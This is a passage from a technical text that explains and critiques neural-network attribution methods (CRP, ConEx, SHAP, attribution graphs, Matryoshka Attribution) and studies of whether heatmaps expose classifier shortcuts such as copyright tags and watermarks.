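Each row sums to the relevance of the units kept, because the basic rule conserves relevance when there are no biases. These sums can rank hidden units more accurately than a viewer judging from the ordinary heatmap. In one photograph of a dog, "fur" had more total relevance than "eye", but the "eye" pixels looked more important because there were only a few of them, while the relevance of "fur" was spread over a large area.

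In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps or drops whole feature maps. For the Northern Flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, but the most relevant feature map in the chosen layer responded to dots. CRP located that map's relevance on the bird's torso. A "red spot" map was relevant at the head and at a red stripe in the tail.

A user can also stop one layer down to see how a unit's relevance divides among the units below it. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a map that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" got much of its relevance from maps for wood and colourful plumage. Each analysis takes about as long as one backward pass.

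### Choosing example images by relevance

A heatmap for a hidden unit doesn't show what the unit detects. People usually name a unit by looking at the images that activate it most, but later layers may make little use of the unit in those images. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose Relevance Maximization, which picks the images in which the unit has the highest relevance for a prediction.

The two criteria can pick different images even in the small network. Here x1 plays the part of the unit to be named:

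| Input (x1, x2) | Activation of x1 | Relevance of x1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The first input has the higher activation, but x1 counts against the output there. The second has the higher relevance.

One feature map in VGG16 shows how ranking classes by relevance instead of activation can change the label given to a unit. Of the ten classes that activated the map most on average, eight were kinds of car and the others were bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which it was most relevant were alligator, limousine and crocodile. Achtibat and colleagues concluded that the map responds to cars and to coarse patterns, and that the network uses the patterns mainly to recognise reptiles. Ignoring signs, the map accounted for 5.1% of the total relevance in the alligator photograph where it was most relevant, but only 0.8% in the ambulance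 photograph that activated it most.

Relevance is proportional to the output it starts from, so this selection favours images that the network classifies confidently. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets of images, since activation shows what can excite a unit and relevance shows when the network uses that unit.

### Laptops and remote controls

Units that respond to the same thing can also have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues found four feature maps in another version of VGG16 that all respond to buttons or keys. Anyone who compared only their activations might conclude that they were redundant. But their relevance differed between a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop:

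| What the feature map seems to detect | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| Round buttons (two maps) | Positive | Negative |
| Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| A mixture of round and angular keys | About zero | About zero |

The fourth map was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". The network seems to use small differences between kinds of button to tell the classes apart. Similarly, in the small network, h1 and h2 both rise when the left pixel brightens, but only h1 supports the output.

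This evidence consists of relevance scores for example photographs. It would be stronger if switching off the round-button maps raised the "laptop" logit in many photographs of laptops.

### The choice of rule and the choice of parts

CRP's results, like LRP's, depend on the propagation rule. With the positive-only rule in the hidden layer, the path through h1 still gives (2, 4), but the path through h2 changes from (−3, 2) to (−1, 0), which no longer includes the support x2 gave by lowering h2. Achtibat and colleagues used the positive-only rule in most convolutional layers of their image models, so their heatmaps can leave out such effects.

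CRP also needs a list of parts to trace. For simplicity, Achtibat and colleagues treat each feature map as one concept, although they acknowledge that a concept generally involves several maps. The choice matters even when every calculation is exact. The small network's hidden activations, (3, 1), are also the sum of 2·(1, 1) and 1·(1, −1). Tracing these two directions instead of the two units gives:

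```
                        share of output     x1     x2
2 · (1, 1)                     2             2      0
1 · (1, −1)                    3            −3      6
total                          5            −1      6
```

One of the two units supports the output and the other opposes it, whereas both of these directions support it. The totals for x1 and x2 are the same either way, but whether a concept "counted against the class" depends on how the user divided the layer. The subspaces of Chormai and colleagues are one way to choose the parts by their relevance instead of using the network's units.

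### Heatmaps for named concepts

CRP starts with a unit that a person then has to name, whereas *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with names such as "yellow beak". Its software proposes attributes for each class, and a segmentation model finds those attributes in photographs. ConEx keeps the attributes that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. For each of these, it computes a mean-difference vector between the attribute's segments and those of other concepts.

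Averaging this vector over positions gives each feature map one weight for the concept. ConEx uses the weights in four steps:

```
presence     M = min( 1, ReLU(Σ weight_h · map_h) / reference value )
importance   I = M · Σ ReLU(weight_h) · R_h
effect       w = [ p(image) − p(image with the concept's region set to zero) ] / p(image)
final map      = Σ over concepts of w · I
```

The reference value is the highest such sum in the average of the concept's examples, R_h is the relevance of feature map h at that position, and p is the probability of the class. Suppose two feature maps have concept weights of 1 and −0.5, activations of 3 and 1, and relevances of 6 and −1. The weighted sum of the activations is 1·3 − 0.5·1 = 2.5, so if the reference value is 5, the presence is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Only the first map has a positive weight, so the importance is 0.5·6 = 3. If blanking the region lowers the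 class probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the effect is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25, and the concept adds 3·0.25 = 0.75 to the final map at this position.

Multiplying a concept's presence by relevance removes places where the concept is visible but irrelevant, and places where something else is relevant. It doesn't prove that the network used the named concept. If a bird classifier relied only on the colour yellow, the concept "beak" could still have high presence and high relevance at a yellow beak. Blanking the beak would not show whether the network used its colour or its shape, because it removes both.

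The formula has two other weaknesses. It can count the same relevance under both "beak" and "yellow beak", so the final map does not divide the output into shares. It can also make evidence against the class look like evidence for it, because if a region has negative relevance and blanking it raises the probability, I and w are both negative and their product is positive.

Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx outperformed earlier heatmap and concept methods in tests on several datasets and architectures. ConEx produces localised maps only for convolutional networks, because a position in a later layer of a vision transformer need not correspond to the same place in the image. For vision transformers, it provides concept vectors and class-level explanations.

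### Scores for a language model's features

In a language model, the parts to score are often the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest score is gradient times input, applied to a feature:

```
score_i = z_i · (d_i · g)
```

Here z_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction in the dictionary, and g is the gradient of the logit at that layer. If the dictionary contained the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), their scores in the small network would be 2 and 3, the shares calculated above.

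Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP and similar scores predict what happens when someone changes a feature. They used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. Both were right about three quarters of the time. They then computed each feature's scores for the probes' outputs and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.

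To measure actual effects, the researchers raised one feature at a time at the last token and recorded how much GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" changed relative to its logit for "awful". They did this for 116 features that were active often enough and had a weight in the linear probe. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the effects, with bold marking those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

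| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| SHAP, neural probe | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

At a correlation of 0.28, the ranking by SHAP accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect. SHAP also failed to predict whether raising a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful", while the plain probe weights predicted this moderately well.

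The failure on direction has a simple explanation, at least for the linear probe. A feature's average SHAP value there is:

```
probe weight · (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average in 100 background sentences)
```

Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between their average activations should be close to zero, and its sign depends largely on chance. Suppose a feature has a probe weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the 2,000 sentences. Its score is −0.04 if the background average is 0.52, but 0.04 if another background sample averages 0.48. The weight is the same in both cases, and its sign is the natural way to predict the effect of raising the feature. The result is a good reason not to average signed scores, but weak evidence that SHAP gets the direction wrong for a single sentence.

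In a separate test on 100 individual sentences, the researchers switched off active features. Each sentence's own SHAP values correlated with the signed effects at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, while the averaged values correlated at −0.31 and −0.44. The sentence-level values predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did, but still poorly. They were no better at predicting its size, and for the neural probe they were clearly worse (0.08 against 0.37).

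Some of the disagreement may also come from the study's design rather than from SHAP. The scores explain the probes, whereas the effects are changes in GPT-2's own logits. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose to measure effects on GPT-2 because it is the model people want to explain. But a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2's later layers don't use, and even a perfect explanation of the probe would then predict the wrong effect on GPT-2.

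Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they instead deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. All these results come from one layer of one small, old model, so they may not hold for other layers or models. Still, they show that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence of accuracy, since the three methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects.

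### Attribution graphs

Relevance scores for one layer don't show how that layer's features arose. An attribution graph links features across layers, from the tokens of one prompt to the logits. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method in 2025, and Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

Besides its attention layers, a transformer has multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

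The method then fixes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt. This removes the remaining nonlinear steps between one feature and the next, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Each contribution is an edge in the graph:

```
edge from s to t = z_s · (d_s · J · e_t)
```

Here z_s is the activation of the source feature, d_s is the direction it writes, e_t is the direction the target feature reads, and J describes how the fixed layers pass information from the source to the target. With a cross-layer transcoder, one adds these terms over all the layers the source writes to.

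The small network already has this form if its inputs and hidden units stand for features. At (1, 2), the edges are:

```
x1 → h1    1        x1 → h2     3        h1 → output     6
x2 → h1    2        x2 → h2    −2        h2 → output    −1
```

The edges into each unit add up to its weighted sum. Dividing each edge by that sum gives the fractions that CRP uses.

A real graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the final logit and the edges that accounted for 95% of the edge effect. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts then derived the final circuit from the graph. The published diagram therefore depends on the pruning threshold and human judgement as well as the model.

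The graph can also end at a concept instead of a logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features that lead to a linear probe's output. This can explain how a concept became decodable from a layer, but it doesn't show whether the model later uses that concept.

As in CP-LRP, fixing the attention weights hides the effect of a token that affects the output only by changing those weights. To address this, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention weights in terms of pairs of features and adds that information to the graph.

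The graph also omits inactive features. At x1 = 1, x2 = 4, the unit h2 is off, so the graph contains only h1, and x2 contributes 8 of the output of 10. But removing x2 lowers the output by 11, from 10 to −1. The other 3 comes from h2, which turns on without x2 to suppress it and lowers the output.

### What the error nodes leave out

Transcoders do not reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the method adds the difference back as an error term, calculated separately for each prompt. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a transcoder that always predicted zero would also achieve it, with the error terms containing the whole MLP output.

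An error node has an outgoing effect but no description and no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. Suppose someone explains the small network's hidden layer with a dictionary that contains only the direction (1, 1). The reconstruction of (3, 1) is (2, 2), and the error is (1, −1):

| | Vector | Share of the output | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
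| Error | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 | 6 |

The reconstruction captures 80% of the squared length of the activation vector, but the error supplies 60% of the output. The graph would show the error node's contribution of 3, but not how much of it comes from x1 and x2. A reader would see a single path, in which x1 supports the output and x2 does nothing, although x2 has a total score of 6 and x1 has −1.

The missing part can be just as important in a real model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features, where error nodes hold whatever the features fail to capture. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, severely disrupts the model.

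Xie and Al-Moubayed left out the reconstruction error, running GPT-2 on reconstructed activations both before and after changing a feature. The comparison isolates the feature's effect, but in a version of GPT-2 that lacks the unexplained part of that layer's activations.

### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) finds scores by training instead of by a fixed formula. It seeks a ranking in which the top k components are enough to preserve the model's behaviour, for any k. The components can be neurons, attention heads, autoencoder features or connections between larger parts of the model.

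Training uses pairs of prompts, an original and a variant with a different correct answer. At each step, the method picks a random k and mixes each component's output with its output on the variant:

```
mixed output = α · (computed output) + (1 − α) · (output on the variant)
α_i = sigmoid(s_i + c)
```

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method sets c so that the values of α sum to k, then adjusts the scores s to favour the original answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the values of α are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Each component's α increases with k, so the larger selections contain the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

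Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient of the loss matches gradient times input, calculated for the mixed model and shifted so that the scores sum to zero. They also prove that, on average, the first step of ordinary gradient descent gives a similarly shifted version of Integrated Gradients, with some parts of the path weighted more than others. Any advantage over these older methods must therefore come from further training.

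The method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark when the paper was written, and the second-best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark tests how well small parts of a language model can do the work of the whole model. The score compares how strongly a selection of those parts favors the correct answer with how strongly the full model does, averaged over selections of different sizes. Selections that exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selections favored the correct answer much more strongly than the full model did.

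This can happen when a selection leaves out components that oppose the answer. In the small network, keeping h1 and setting h2 to zero gives an output of 6 instead of 5. A high score is therefore good evidence that the method finds components that favour an answer, but not that those components reproduce the model's full computation. The method also trains on the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large selections. They propose a second measure that counts how often a selection still favours the correct answer and gives more weight to small selections. They report that their method also does well on this measure.

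When the components are autoencoder features, the autoencoder's error gets its own score. If the error ranks high, this is a sign that the named features don't account for the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also point out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover their own method, because its scores need not sum to a change in output. They add that their method directly optimises the user's task, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues had asked for. This is a fair reply for users whose question matches the training objective. But the method learns one set of scores for a whole collection of prompts, so it can give a high rank to a component that contributes nothing to a particular answer.

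## Whether explanations reveal a model's shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the designers did not mean the model to use. Researchers can check whether an explanation method has correctly identified a shortcut by adding the suspected cue to an image, or removing it, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### A horse classifier that read the copyright tag

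Clever Hans was a horse that caused a scientific sensation around 1900 because he seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was actually reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

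Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut by using layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The classifiers had almost equal test scores for "horse" (an average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%). One classifier's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, while the other's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs, which came from Flickr, had a copyright tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked the tags for years.

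The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and the second classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because a relevance score alone may not show whether a model depends on a feature, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies.

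The model that relied on the tag was a linear classifier using hand-designed image features called Fisher vectors, not a neural network. The neural network used the horses, and removing the tag left its output virtually unchanged. Lapuschkin and colleagues think it benefited from earlier training on the larger and more varied ImageNet collection. But neural networks can learn this shortcut too. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network learned to separate the PASCAL horses from ImageNet photographs, and its heatmaps gave higher scores to watermarks, bars and fences than to the horses.

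The neural network in the original comparison had a different shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the software filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at each photograph's border. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". The heatmaps showed this, but the researchers had inspected them for all 20 classes without noticing, probably because a strip of sky beside an aeroplane doesn't look suspicious. They found the shortcut only with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups a class's heatmaps by similarity so that a person can inspect each group. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

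Whether a cue counts as a shortcut can also depend on what people want from the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that played the Atari game Pinball by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch. The heatmaps gave the flippers no relevance. Nudging is a good strategy in the game, but on a real table the machine would register a tilt and end the player's turn.

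### A watermark in photographs of safes

Concept-based methods can help identify which hidden units respond to a shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues examined an ImageNet photograph of a safe, for which the ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. They used Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to find the feature maps most relevant in that band. The images that activated these feature maps most suggested that the maps detect white strokes. The images in which the maps were most relevant suggested that the network uses them mainly for white lettering.

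The researchers then set the 20 most relevant feature maps to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The feature maps helped the prediction but were not decisive, so the network could also recognise this safe by other features. Achtibat and colleagues take this to verify that the network works correctly on images without watermarks, but one photograph is not enough evidence for that. Switching off feature maps that respond to white lettering could also remove legitimate evidence, such as the numbers on a dial. Editing the watermark out of many photographs would be a more direct test.

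They also looked for other classes in which one of these feature maps was highly relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye. A heatmap for the safe alone could not have shown how many classes shared the problem. The same feature map also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it to remove the shortcut could therefore make the network worse at recognising other classes, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes affected by the shortcut.

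### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues planted a shortcut to test TCAV, which measures how consistently a step towards a concept raises a class's logit. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every photograph of a cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, a random word replaced the correct caption in 30% of the photographs.

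A network's accuracy on photographs without captions gave an estimate of which cue it used. For cabs, this accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and TCAV likewise gave the image concept a higher score than the caption concept. For cucumbers, accuracy rose as the training captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept.

This agreement is encouraging, but as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of whether a network uses them. A network might have learned to recognise a cab from either the vehicle or the caption, just as the car detector needed only one of two headlights. Removing the caption would then not lower its accuracy, even though the caption alone would also have been enough. Pasting the word "cab" onto photographs of cucumbers would reveal this.

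The researchers also tested whether people could use heatmaps to tell which mattered more to the network, the image or the caption. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, a participant saw four images with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

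The result is good evidence that judging such maps by eye is unreliable, but weaker evidence that TCAV is better, because no participant saw TCAV scores. TCAV also had the advantage of producing one number for each of the two candidate cues, whereas participants had to weigh scattered bright pixels. Adding up the relevance inside and outside the caption separately would have made the comparison fairer.

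### Looking for a black border

Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study, in which they fine-tuned two image classifiers and made one of them rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and answered yes or no to whether it had affected the prediction. Each of the five methods had its own group of 25 people from Mechanical Turk, who did not need any background in AI. These are the results for three of the methods:

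| Method | Said yes when the border mattered | Said no when it didn't | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 161.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 127.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 103.4% |

Guessing gives a sum of 100%. Integrated Gradients did barely better, yet its users reported the highest confidence, about 77%. CRP's users were almost as confident (about 76%) but rated its explanations the least clear. Integrated Gradients might well do better in other tests, but these participants' confidence and clarity ratings were poor guides to accuracy.

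Even with CRP, users wrongly said yes in 27.4% of the cases where the border had no effect. If one classifier in ten relied on such a border and the same rates applied, only about 27% of the yes answers would be correct. That could be acceptable for a first screening, if someone then removes the border and checks the output.

There are several reasons for caution about CRP's advantage. CRP's inventors designed and ran the study, which tested only one kind of shortcut and one network architecture. They write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. That is normal planning if they set the number in advance, but if they set it after seeing results, the study would overstate the evidence. The participants also knew which artifact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the outcome and recommend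 testing it separately.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a new classifier often doesn't know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

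They compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
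| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network against normal network, on images without tags | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight a visible tag when the network relies on it. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of reliance. The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. The similarity between the shortcut network's maps and the expected map was only 0.13 to 0.21.

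The third row covers an engineer who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning in this case. Their results clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, because the other methods' maps differed considerably between the two networks. The conclusion still seems right in practice, since the engineer has no normal network for comparison, two normal networks might also produce different maps, and no map can highlight a tag that is absent from the image.

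Lapuschkin and colleagues had a better chance of finding the shortcut because a fifth of the horse photographs contained the tag. Their discovery shows that heatmaps can expose a shortcut nobody suspected if it appears in the images people inspect and looks out of place there. The aeroplane padding appeared in the images but did not look out of place, and people missed it.

TCAV has a similar limit, because the user must choose the concepts to test. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected reliance on the tag or the stripes when they tested those concepts, but not reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal networks. However, TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

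Automatic concept discovery does not necessarily solve the problem. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, ACE's segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut and others did not. These are the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on one:

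| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty classifier 3 and a normal one 4, whereas those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations seem to have raised doubts among unwarned participants without making the problem clear enough for them to reject the classifier.

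Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". But even if explanations from faulty and normal networks differ measurably, someone with only one network may not know what the difference means.

### An Alzheimer's classifier and the published histology

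In medicine, researchers can compare an explanation with what is known about a disease. Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, trained networks to distinguish 117 patients with probable Alzheimer's disease from 219 people without it. The inputs were brain maps of a magnetic relaxation rate that rises with iron concentration in grey matter. Balanced accuracy averaged 75.6% over 30 training runs.

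The researchers applied CRP to the run with the best validation accuracy and subtracted the average maps for patients from those for healthy people. The most relevant feature maps had high relevance in and next to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. This agrees with published microscope studies of tissue, which have found increased iron there in Alzheimer's disease. A conventional analysis of the same scans also found a higher relaxation rate in the patients' basal ganglia. The median on the left side was 30.8 per second in patients and 29.0 in healthy people.

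The agreement makes it more plausible that the network used a real sign of the disease, but the check was not fully independent. Tinauer and colleagues had no tissue from these patients, so they could compare the maps only with general findings. Training also rewarded the network for placing relevance inside the brain, and the researchers selected models with at least 95% of their relevance there. The lack of suspicious relevance outside the brain is therefore not evidence that the network avoided shortcuts by itself.

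The training did not specifically force relevance into the basal ganglia. However, these structures have a high relaxation rate even in healthy people, about 29 per second compared with 16 in the hippocampus, and relevance propagation may give them high scores partly for that reason. Comparing the maps with those from a network with random weights would help show how much of the pattern comes from training.

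Even relevance in the right place does not show which property the network used. The maps show the size and shape of the basal ganglia as well as their iron content, and either could differ between the groups. The network could also have used a shortcut inside the brain. If patients moved more than healthy people during the scan, it could have learned to detect the resulting blur, and its heatmap might still highlight the basal ganglia.
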